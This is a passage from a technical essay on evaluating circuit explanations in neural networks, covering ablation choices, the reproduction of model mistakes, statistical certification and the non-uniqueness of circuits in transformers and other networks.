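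The objection has less force for the ten small transformers in the study whose mechanism researchers had specified in advance, because the right circuit is known independently of the yardstick. In one of these models, the known circuit gave the full model's answer 99.9% of the time. When Geng and colleagues compared it with altered versions of the same size, zero ablation scored the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of pairs, with an average loss of 61 points. Resampling did so in 1.1% of pairs, with a loss of less than a tenth of a point. I think the study makes a strong case against choosing circuits by zero ablation, and a weaker one against resampling.

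Geng and colleagues also tested whether distortion causes the misrankings. They selected 100 pairs of circuits whose misranking persisted on new prompts. Without changing either circuit, they replaced some of the substituted signals with the full model's original ones. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, reversed the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available signal groups was enough.

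These reversals show that the ranking depends on the surrounding signals, but 96% probably overstates the share of misrankings that distortion explains. The search tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, and one reversal was enough to count as a success. If the two circuits had similar scores, random changes to their inputs would sometimes reverse their order anyway. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often that happens. Restored signals can also supply information that the circuit would not have computed, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

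### Do circuits reproduce a model's mistakes?

A circuit can also match the model on average by performing the task better than the model. GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name on fewer than 1% of Mary and John sentences, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with it more than 99% of the time. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore measured agreement separately on the sentences the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

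With mean ablation, the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand had a faithfulness of 0.956 and agreed with nearly all of the model's correct answers. It reproduced only 15.2% of the model's mistakes and gave the right name for the other 84.8%, since there are only two names to choose from. Three circuits from automatic searches reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the mistakes, even though those searches were meant to match the model's full output and not just its correct answers.

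Mistakes can be hard to reproduce even when they are common in the data used to find a circuit, so rarity alone may not explain the difficulty. On a set of difficult science questions, a Gemma model's mistakes made up 38.4% of that data, but a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced only 54.4% of them, compared with 80.3% of the correct answers. In a circuit search on the Mary and John task, giving mistakes half of the total weight raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

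Some of the gap arises because the model's mistakes tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance can flip. For one circuit in a Llama model, agreement on correct science answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% when Zhang and colleagues counted only answers as close as the model's mistakes. That is lower than the 54.9% agreement on the mistakes themselves. In the Mary and John task, however, the gap remained in every comparison after they matched the answers for closeness.

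Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the hand-traced circuit by adding attention heads it had left out, each at a particular word. They selected 63 of these additions and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong:

| Circuit | Mistakes reproduced | Correct answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| With 63 chosen additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |
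| With random additions (median) | 29.3% | – |
| With a constant push towards the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.9% |

The last row shows that the larger circuit doesn't succeed merely by choosing the repeated name more often. Random additions account for about a quarter of the improvement, so some of it comes simply from including more of the model. The original circuit has 26 heads, each at one kind of position, so the repair's 63 additions more than triple the number of places where a head is active.

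The additions showed that the object in the sentence affects the choice of name. Zhang and colleagues took 137 mistakes that only the larger circuit reproduced and changed the information that the added heads read from the object's position, as if "gave a bone to" had been "gave a snack to". This corrected 107 of the mistakes. When they held the S-inhibition heads at their outputs from before the change, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object seems to change how strongly the S-inhibition heads steer the model away from the repeated name. The original circuit's description accounts well for the correct answers, but it gives no reason to expect this effect.

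### Formal tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) was an early attempt to replace informal judgements about circuits with statistical tests. It used three strict tests. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to outscore each other about equally often. Independence requires that, after the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's. Minimality requires every edge in the circuit to matter more than randomly added irrelevant edges.

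The study applied these tests to the known circuits of two compiled transformers and to four circuits that researchers had found by hand:

| Test | Compiled circuits | Induction | Docstring | Mary and John | Number task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

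The two GPT-2 circuits failed every test. About half of the edges in the number circuit, and about a fifth of those in the Mary and John circuit, could be removed without reducing faithfulness.

The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each prompt, so a circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 3 above it on half the prompts and 3 below it on the rest passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no clear difference, which is more likely with fewer prompts. The study did not measure how often these two tests miss a real difference.

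The circuits did much better against random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, while the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Circuit size probably explains some of this difference. Geng and colleagues count 24 edges in the docstring circuit and 235 in the number circuit. If each of the model's edges independently had a 90% chance of being included, a random circuit would contain the whole docstring circuit about 8% of the time and the whole number circuit practically never.

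Some later studies have kept the comparison with random sets. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested 75 circuits, and each beat all 100 random edge sets of the same size. This control is easier to beat than the 2024 control, which built its random circuits from complete paths, because edges drawn separately may not form a useful route from the prompt to the answer.

A circuit can beat a random set of heads without matching the model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a circuit of 189 heads that performed far better than a random set, but also better than the intact model. If the aim is to explain the model, the extra performance is an error, and it may mean that the circuit omits parts that lower the model's performance.

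*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a different control and describes the 2024 tests as the closest existing practice. A researcher applies the same search to a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the search finds an equally convincing result there, the original result is weak evidence of what training produced. For probes, this control eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller.

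### How much of a score is sampling error?

Any faithfulness score is an average over a sample of prompts and replacements, and another sample would give a different number. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that researchers seldom report this uncertainty. They also tend to check the average as results come in, and may stop when it looks good. With enough checks, the average is quite likely to look good at some point by chance. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it is only valid if the number of runs was fixed beforehand.

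Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses confidence sequences instead. A 95% confidence sequence gives a range after every run, and there is a 95% chance that *all* of these ranges contain the true average. The researcher can therefore check at any time and stop for any reason, which is why statisticians call the method anytime-valid. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version extends this far on either side of the average after n runs:

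bₙ = √( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), with δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Here δ is the total risk of error, 0.05 in this case, and δₙ is the part assigned to run n. After 2,000 runs, the range extends 0.070 on either side. If the number of runs were fixed in advance, it would extend 0.030, so being able to keep checking more than doubles the uncertainty. A more efficient version narrows the range when the scores vary little. In Asiaee's GPT-2 experiments, the range extended only about 0.005 on either side.

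The method also lets researchers test likely failures more often without biasing the average. If they test a suspicious intervention twice as often as planned, each of those results counts half as much. When they scan many circuits and report the best, they have to divide δ by the number of circuits, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high.

In Asiaee's results on the Mary and John task, restoring the clean activations of three name-mover heads in a corrupted run recovered 96.4% of the logit difference on average. It took 110 runs to establish that the true average was at least 90%. But those activations already depend on what earlier heads computed in the clean run, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example. So although the result is good evidence that restoring these heads restores the behaviour, it is poor evidence that they produce it alone.

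The certified number also depends on which interventions are used. Asiaee tested compressed versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits by swapping some of their internal values between images. One version agreed with the original network 99.0% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Each figure is valid for the population of tests it was measured on.

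He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate how many runs are needed to certify a claim about a circuit. Suppose a researcher claims that copying a small set of heads from another prompt gives that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true rate and 90%, so a true rate of 91% requires about 25 times as many runs as a true rate of 95%. He, Wu and colleagues audited 223 claims about circuits in seven language models and certified 220 of them, and 89% of the run counts fell within the range they had predicted.

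Some questions about how a network works can't be settled by running more input-output tests. He and colleagues built two small networks with different internal connections but the same output probabilities for every input when read after a fixed delay, so no number of these tests could distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials.

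The search for a circuit also depends on a sample, though the discussion so far has treated the circuit as fixed. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, find that drawing new prompts from the same source or rephrasing the prompts can produce a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the choice of data by repeating the search on many samples with some examples deleted. It leaves out components whose membership is uncertain and guarantees that the circuit stays the same under a limited number of edits to the data. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a circuit's output stays close to the model's over a continuous range of inputs, which removes sampling error within that range.

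Wu and colleagues also found that circuits with good average scores can do extremely badly on individual prompts. They consider this largely harmless because the worst scores often come from how researchers define the measure. For example, a score that divides by the strength of the model's preference becomes huge when that preference is close to zero. But models also tend to make mistakes on prompts where they have almost no preference, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should check those prompts before dismissing them.

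### Causal relevance and causal role

A precise, repeatable effect shows that a component is causally relevant. It doesn't establish the component's causal role, which is the operation it performs, because several operations could produce the same effect.

The zebra finches recovered their song after permanently losing the song region, which shows that the region isn't indispensable but does not fully settle its role. It may supply a background signal that downstream circuits normally depend on but can learn to do without. Or it may generate the song, as the brief silencing alone would suggest, and the birds may have relearned the song using other regions.

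Ablating a head is like silencing the region suddenly. The later layers cannot adapt to the missing signal, whereas they could if training continued without the head. A large drop in performance may therefore mean either that the head computes the answer or that it supplies something the later layers need in order to work, as head B does in the first example of this section.

Researchers need an experiment whose expected result differs depending on which role a component plays. Hu and colleagues describe such an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. Activity in both halves of a motor region predicted the movement. The halves might have held the plan separately, backed each other up, or depended on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not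 recovered by the end of the delay. The results fit two halves that can each hold the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one half would not have shown where the recovery came from.

### Testing a stated role

In an interchange intervention on a language model, a researcher states what value a component holds and predicts the model's answer after replacing that value. Wang and colleagues used this idea by reversing the name or position signal in the S-inhibition heads and observing how the model's preference changed.

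Suppose a model adds three numbers, and a researcher claims that component X holds the sum of the first two. If the claim is right, copying X from a run on 3 + 5 + 1 into a run on 1 + 2 + 4 should replace the subtotal 3 with 8 and change the answer from 7 to 12. If X held only the first number, the answer would be 3 + 2 + 4 = 9.

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests the same claim with replacements that should make no difference. The researcher copies X from a run in which the first two numbers have the same sum, such as 2 + 1 + 9. If the claim is right, the answer stays at 7.

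| What X holds | Answer after copying X from 3 + 5 + 1 | Answer after copying X from 2 + 1 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 12 | 7 |
| Only the first number | 9 | 8 |
| Nothing the model uses | 7 | 7 |

The last column is 7 both when the claim is true and when X does nothing, so replacing X alone can't distinguish the two cases. Full causal scrubbing also replaces everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from random prompts. If the subtotal is in another component, Y, this scrambles Y and makes the answer wrong. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, inside and outside the circuit. An ordinary faithfulness test replaces only what is outside the circuit, so it doesn't check what the circuit's own components do.

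*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) used the method on a network that steers a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese, to test the hypothesis that 11 of its internal channels track the cheese's position. Copying these channels' activations from another maze with the cheese in the same place hardly changed the network's behaviour, while copying them from mazes with the cheese elsewhere changed it significantly. The first result suggests that the channels carry little else that affects the mouse's path, and the second suggests that the network uses them.

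Causal scrubbing requires a lot of computation when the hypothesis is complicated. Conmy and colleagues point out that every path through a branching hypothesis needs its own replacement values. A hypothesis with ten successive steps and two routes at each has 1,024 paths. ACDC avoids most of this computation because it tests only which connections matter, not what information they carry.

Hypotheses that are too detailed can also pass the test. If a researcher claims that X holds the first two numbers separately, they may copy X only from runs with the same two numbers, so the answer stays at 7 even if X holds only their sum. A researcher who claimed that every component holds the entire prompt could replace each activation only with itself, and the hypothesis would pass perfectly. Scrubbing can therefore detect when a hypothesis leaves out information that a component uses, but not when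 it includes information that the component ignores. Bereska and Gavves rank scrubbing as the most permissive of three related methods, and full causal abstraction, which compares the explanation and the network under matching interventions, as the strictest.

Even a hypothesis with the right amount of detail can describe the wrong calculation. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses a network in which one node holds 1/x, where x is always positive, and an explanation in which that node holds x. Two prompts with the same x also have the same 1/x, so every replacement that the explanation permits leaves the node unchanged. The wrong explanation therefore gets the same perfect score as the correct one. A researcher could find this mistake by reading the node's value on a few prompts, because the value would fall as x rises.

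## Is there only one circuit for a behaviour?

Two explanations can also fit equally well when they name different components, because circuits with different members can reproduce the same behaviour.

### Minimal sufficient sets

A set of components is sufficient if the model still shows the behaviour after researchers ablate everything outside the set. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller subset of it is sufficient.

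Suppose a model has four components, A, B, C and D, and gives the right answer exactly when it has both A and B, or both C and D. Of the 16 possible sets, seven are sufficient, but only {A, B} and {C, D} are minimal, and they share no components. No single component is necessary, because removing any one leaves one pair intact. Which pair a greedy search finds depends on the component it removes first.

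As long as adding components never hurts performance, a component is necessary exactly when every minimal sufficient set contains it. In real networks, adding components can hurt performance, which also makes minimality harder to check. If two components in a circuit cancel each other out, removing only one of them changes the score. A researcher who removes components one at a time would therefore call the circuit minimal, even though it works just as well with both removed.

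Two separate sets of components can each break a behaviour when removed, even if the model has only one circuit for it. If the only route runs from A to B to the answer, removing either A or B breaks the behaviour, but {A, B} is the only minimal sufficient set.

### Checking every explanation of a small network

A mechanism is identifiable if only one explanation fits all the evidence a researcher could collect. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds in MLPs small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They trained the MLPs on Boolean functions, which take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output.

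*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a study that tried two strategies: finding a circuit and then working out its algorithm, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Both led to many valid explanations. A network could contain several circuits that made no errors, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the causal tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

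One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a network computes whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Neuron P turns on if at least one input is on, and neuron Q turns on if both are. The output neuron could be computing "P and not Q" or "exactly one of P and Q". These rules disagree only when Q is on and P is off, which no input can cause. A researcher could force the neurons into that state and look at the output, but this would only show what the network does in a state that never occurs normally.

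### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested every subset of a small group of neurons, which is feasible even though checking every explanation of a language model is not. The study responded to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a 32-billion-parameter model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. The demonstration did not show whether all 18 neurons were needed or whether removing a different set could have had the same effect.

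Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets. The questions took two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", for example, the model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz looked for neurons that pushed the model towards the halfway answer, here "Simba", when their activations came from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". An answer counted as flipped if the model then preferred the halfway answer to the final one, "Scar" in this example.

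| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 | 7 | 7 |

So the whole group was rarely necessary, and 17 of the 28 flipped questions had at least two separate subsets that could each flip the answer. These alternatives were more common when the model's confidence was low. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the right answer's logit led by less than 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after some of the data had been seen.

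The pattern may reflect how close each answer was more than how the model is wired. If the neurons' effects are additive, two separate subsets can each flip an answer only when the whole group's effect is more than twice the answer's lead, which is easier when the lead is small. Yavuz found that the effects were roughly additive, and also points out that many small subsets can flip an answer when the lead is small.

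The flipping subsets also aren't sufficient sets as defined above, because they change the model's answer instead of producing it. Two neurons that act in sequence on the same path could each change the answer. Yavuz did not trace the connections between neurons, so subsets that share no neurons may still belong to one circuit.

In another experiment, Yavuz found many alternative subsets within a group of neurons that seems to carry no information about the question. Zeroing 12 neurons in a smaller Qwen model lowered the right answer's lead by 27% on multiple-choice questions about capital cities, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. For each question, between 15 and 306 minimal subsets produced at least half of the full group's effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, so the neurons mostly supplied a constant.

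The effects in this experiment were almost perfectly additive, and additivity alone produces many alternatives. Twelve neurons with equal effects, for example, would have 924 minimal subsets that reach half of the total effect. Counting alternatives is therefore not very informative without also asking what the neurons contribute.

### Two nearly separate sets of heads

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, compared much larger sets in Mamba-2, a state-space model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Each head has a gate that controls how strongly a token changes the summary, and many gates respond strongly to boundary tokens such as newlines and the start-of-text marker.

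They selected heads in two ways. Set A contains heads whose gates respond specifically to the start marker, while set B contains the heads with the highest activation. In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, each set has 254 heads, and only 13 heads are in both. Jiang and Zhang suppressed each set's output and measured how much the prediction error rose, compared with suppressing equally many random heads. They then repeated the test without the shared heads:

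| Model | Tokens to predict | A | B | A without shared heads | B without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | Just after the start | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3 billion | Newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7 billion | Just after the start | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7 billion | Newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Jiang and Zhang conclude that neither method identifies *the* set of heads responsible. The table supports this, because in every row at least one set contains important heads that the other lacks. The table is weaker evidence for two separate circuits. The last row is the only one where both sets still do more damage than random heads without the shared heads. In the row above it, the 13 shared heads seem to account for nearly all of B's effect.

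These are also tests of necessity, so A and B could both be parts of one larger circuit. To show that each set is sufficient, researchers would have to keep one set active and suppress all the other heads.

The signal used to find set A also did little to explain why its heads matter. Suppressing the heads' output raised the prediction error in the table by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, while changing how their gates respond to the input raised it by at most 0.16 nats.

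Jiang and Zhang recommend a check for anyone who has located a set of heads with one method. The researcher selects heads again with a different method, then ablates the heads found only by the first method and, separately, those found only by the second. This takes two ablation runs, and clear damage from either one shows that the other method missed heads that matter to the behaviour.

### Different edges, same accuracy

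*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits with different edges also work differently. Five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. For example, after "A B C D … A B C", the right continuation is D. The copying rule was always the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. For each model, the researchers ran ACDC, the pruning method described earlier, three times on each of the five kinds of prompt, with new words each time. These runs produced the 75 circuits.

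Even repeated runs of the search within one frequency band gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet for each model, the circuits' average accuracy on prompts from another run was within 2% of their accuracy on prompts from their own run.

Circuits for different bands overlapped slightly less than repeated circuits for the same band, which could suggest that the model copies rare words in a special way. To test this, the researchers started with the edges that appeared for all five kinds of prompt and added those that appeared for only one. The added edges improved accuracy on the other kinds of prompt 81% to 97% as much as on their own kind, whereas edges that did something special for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. In all but the smallest model, edges that appeared for at least three of the five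 kinds closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit's accuracy.

A coarser test would have hidden much of this. An edge-level test keeps only the selected connections, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected edge. Suppose one circuit includes a head's connection to layer 8 and another includes the same head's connection to layer 9. A source-level test restores both connections in both circuits, so the difference disappears. The source-level test also makes incomplete circuits look much better. In the largest model, the edges common to all five kinds of prompt retained only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in the edge-level test. Switching to the source-level test raised their accuracy by 85 percentage points.

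To check that their methods could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules. In those six, the circuits for the two rules shared few edges, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes the word-frequency result more convincing, because the same methods found a difference where one existed.

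The researchers also swapped the residual stream between prompts from different frequency bands. In all but the smallest model, the answer matched the swapped-in stream at least 94% of the time. I find this less informative because the swaps were in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. The swaps could succeed even if earlier layers had computed that answer in different ways.

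### How comparison choices change the overlap

The way researchers compare circuits can also create an overlap. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied transformers that predict the next step in simple logical proofs. One was an ordinary network, and the other had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. For each, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit.

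Sheng and Fu compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. On proofs that both versions solved, the average was 0.666, about the score for two lists of ten heads that share eight. But many heads had equal numbers of connections, and the program broke ties by taking heads in a fixed order, which favoured the same heads in both versions. When they broke ties at random, the average fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

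A measured overlap means little unless we know how much overlap to expect by chance. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, against a random baseline of 0.155. Repeated searches in the same sparse model found circuits that overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the random baseline of 0.75 to 0.77 for circuits of that size.

The comparison between the ordinary and sparse versions does not show whether one model contains several circuits, since the two versions have different weights. It does show how much detail a claim about shared circuits needs. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report:

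- which graph they extracted, with the extraction rule and pruning threshold
- how they scored components and broke ties
- whether they treated each head's queries and keys as one node or two
- whether they compared heads, connections or something else
- the random baseline and any control tests that limit the conclusion.

The pruning threshold can affect conclusions about circuit size. Sheng and Fu ranked models with different training histories by circuit size, and one of the rankings changed when they raised the permitted loss from 0.04 to 0.08.

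### Reporting a family of sufficient sets

Instead of choosing one circuit, researchers can report the sufficient sets they found and the conditions under which each one passed. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, propose this for computer simulations based on the fruit fly's connectome, a map of its neurons and their connections. For each tolerance, they look for

C*(ε, ρ) = the smallest number of neurons with average loss ≤ ε and failure rate ≤ ρ

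The loss is the drop in the simulation's task performance, and the failure rate is the share of test runs that fall below a minimum standard. The sizes for different values of ε and ρ form what Mahdavi and colleagues call a sufficiency frontier. Nobody can test every set of neurons, so they report the smallest set their search found within a stated number of tests and don't claim it is the true minimum.

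One of their simulations has 4,604 neurons and produces the rhythm of walking. Other researchers had already published a circuit of 148 of these neurons. All but three of the 148 form the interface, which consists of the neuron that receives the stimulus and the 144 motor neurons whose activity counts as the output. Every candidate circuit has to include the interface, because otherwise a search could remove the neurons that define the task.

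Mahdavi and colleagues therefore also test the interface alone. If it passed, the other neurons in a circuit would explain nothing. They ran each set 32 times with different settings of the simulation:

| Neurons kept besides the interface | Average loss | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| 277, 617 and 1167 (published circuit) | 0.017 | 32 of 32 |
| 277, 617 and 86 | 0.078 | 31 of 32 |
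| 277, 617, 1167 and 86 | 0.0004 | 32 of 32 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, the published circuit is the only qualifying set of its size that the researchers found. At 0.10, they found at least three qualifying sets of 148 or 149 neurons, so whether the circuit looks unique depends on how much loss one accepts. The tolerance applies to the average loss, and the published circuit exceeded both tolerances in its worst run, when it lost 0.332.

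The results of the search depend on the random start as well as the tolerance. Mahdavi and colleagues ran it seven times from different random starts, with up to 400 tests each. Five runs ended with 148 neurons, and the other two runs stopped at 319 and 4,046. Three of the five 148-neuron runs found the published circuit. A researcher who had made only the run that stopped at 4,046 neurons might have reported that walking needs most of the network.

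In another simulation, of 2,488 neurons in the fly's nerve cord, the search seems to have missed a far smaller set. It kept 2,212 neurons even with a tolerance of 0.50, while the baseline of 72 interface neurons alone lost only 0.051.

A similar baseline would make sense for language models, where the interface is everything the researcher never tries to remove. For the Mary and John circuit, the researcher would keep all of GPT-2 small's MLP layers active and ablate all 144 attention heads.

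### No single mechanism, or one described too finely?

If several circuits reproduce a behaviour, there may be no single mechanism to find. And if no experiment favours one of those circuits, a researcher who publishes one as the explanation has chosen it arbitrarily. The best evidence for this view is the study of small networks by Méloux and colleagues, who checked every candidate and found many that met the usual standards.

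Alternatively, the circuits may be variants of one mechanism, described in more detail than the mechanism requires. If three heads all copy the same name to the output, circuits that include different heads have different edges but perform the same steps. A description such as "some of these heads copy the name" would cover all of these circuits. On this view, researchers can still find the mechanism but shouldn't expect it to be a unique list of edges.

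*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes three reasons why searches may return different circuits. The search may be unstable, the same computation may have several minimal circuits, or the model may have separate routes to the answer. It would be wrong to speak of one mechanism only if the routes are separate. Faithfulness scores can't be used to tell these cases apart, because all the circuits may score well and a worse circuit sometimes scores higher than a better one.

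A better test is to remove one circuit and keep the rest of the model. If the model has a complete second route elsewhere, including backups that act only after damage, it should still perform the task. In the copying study, removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits. For each of the other six, the model got at most one of 225 prompts right. So none of these circuits had a working substitute entirely outside it. There could still be two sufficient routes that share an essential part, such as {A, B} and {A, C}.

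Researchers can also look for interventions that would make the proposed mechanisms produce different outputs. In the Mary and John task, suppose one circuit excludes the repeated name based on its position and another excludes it based on the name itself. On ordinary sentences, both output "John". If researchers reverse only the position signal, as Wang and colleagues did, the circuit that relies on position should output the wrong name, while the other should still output "John". Two circuits that differ only in *which* heads carry the position signal should both output the wrong name.

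Swapping intermediate values between the circuits would also help. If both circuits compute the position of the repeated name, copying that position from one circuit into the matching step of the other should change the answer predictably. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the circuits might hold the same information in different forms.

For the copying task, I think the evidence favours one mechanism with many possible edge lists. The circuits work on each other's prompts, removing any of them destroys the behaviour, and the same methods can detect two mechanisms in models trained to have them. But the study compared connections between whole components, so it could have missed differences at particular words or between features inside a component.

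Other behaviours may turn out differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Mahaut and Franzon (2025), who found that language models can produce similar-looking repetition through quite different internal computations.

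## Which level of detail suits which purpose?

If many different edge lists can describe the one mechanism a model uses to copy words, any single list is too detailed. A list of whole layers can be too coarse, fitting every task equally well. Li and Subramani measured both problems in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the Mary and John sentences, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

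For each task they took 1,000 prompts and found a separate circuit for every prompt, made up of the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The units were attention heads and whole MLP layers in one version, and single MLP neurons in the other. The task's circuit, S, contains every unit that appears in at least half of the single-prompt circuits.

### Does a circuit recur, and does it belong to its task?

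Reuse is the share of a prompt's own circuit, Cᵢ, that the task circuit covers:

reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

If a prompt's circuit has 24 units and 21 of them are in the task circuit, the reuse for that prompt is 87.5%.

The specificity gap compares two kinds of damage to the same task, A:

gap(A) = accuracy lost on A by ablating A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A by ablating another task's circuit

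Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers the model's addition score by 60 points, and ablating one of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average. The gap is 2 points, so the addition circuit is hardly more important for addition than a circuit for science questions.

Li and Subramani measure necessity against a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of units of each type, which they call the capacity-conserved control:

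necessity = (accuracy with the random set ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / accuracy of the full model

They ran everything with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which uses a modified gradient:

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
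| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| The same gap with mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Component circuits recur from prompt to prompt, but they are almost the same for every task. Ablating a neuron circuit harms its own task much more than other tasks, but the circuit contains only a very small share of the neurons the method picks out on any one prompt.

The Mary and John task is an exception. Its neuron circuit recurs more than most, yet ablating it leaves accuracy unchanged. An experiment on one Gemma model, using sparse autoencoder features as the units, suggests why. Ablating the 256 features that most prompts shared left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own top features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, and that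 the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Keeping only units that recur in half of the prompts will therefore miss a step that a different unit performs each time.

### Why do component circuits overlap?

Li and Subramani's first explanation is that MLP layers do general work that every task needs. In one Llama model, 17 components appeared in all six task circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. The other three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink, a head that directs most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text.

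The number of MLP layers in these circuits also suggests a simpler reason. The Gemma model from the experiment with features has 26 MLP layers and 208 heads, so a 10% circuit has about 24 components. With EAP-IG, the average addition circuit contained 23.7 MLP layers and 0.3 heads. Any two sets of 24 MLP layers out of 26 share at least 22. These circuits are therefore nearly the whole MLP family, and ablating one may do so much general damage that ablating another task's circuit couldn't do noticeably less.

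The control is also flawed here because the EAP-IG component circuits contain more than half of the MLP layers in every model and task, so too few remain outside to form a random set with the same number. Ablating the controls must therefore have damaged the model less than ablating the circuits did, and the necessity of 0.56 is probably too high. The specificity gap doesn't use the control, so this problem doesn't affect it.

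Li and Subramani also tested smaller sets. They kept only the components that appeared in all 1,000 of a task's circuits, then ablated those that one task had and another lacked. For most tasks, this hurt performance on the other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%. So removing too many components doesn't fully explain the low specificity.

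The second proposed explanation is superposition. Two tasks can use different features in the same MLP layer, and a component circuit will then list that layer for both. This fits the neuron results, although those results would look similar if the tasks used different neurons. The comparison between the two levels also changes both the level of detail and the size of the intervention. A neuron circuit in the Gemma model has about 2,200 neurons on average, under 1% of the total, whereas a single MLP layer has 9,216, so any component circuit that includes an MLP layer is a larger intervention.

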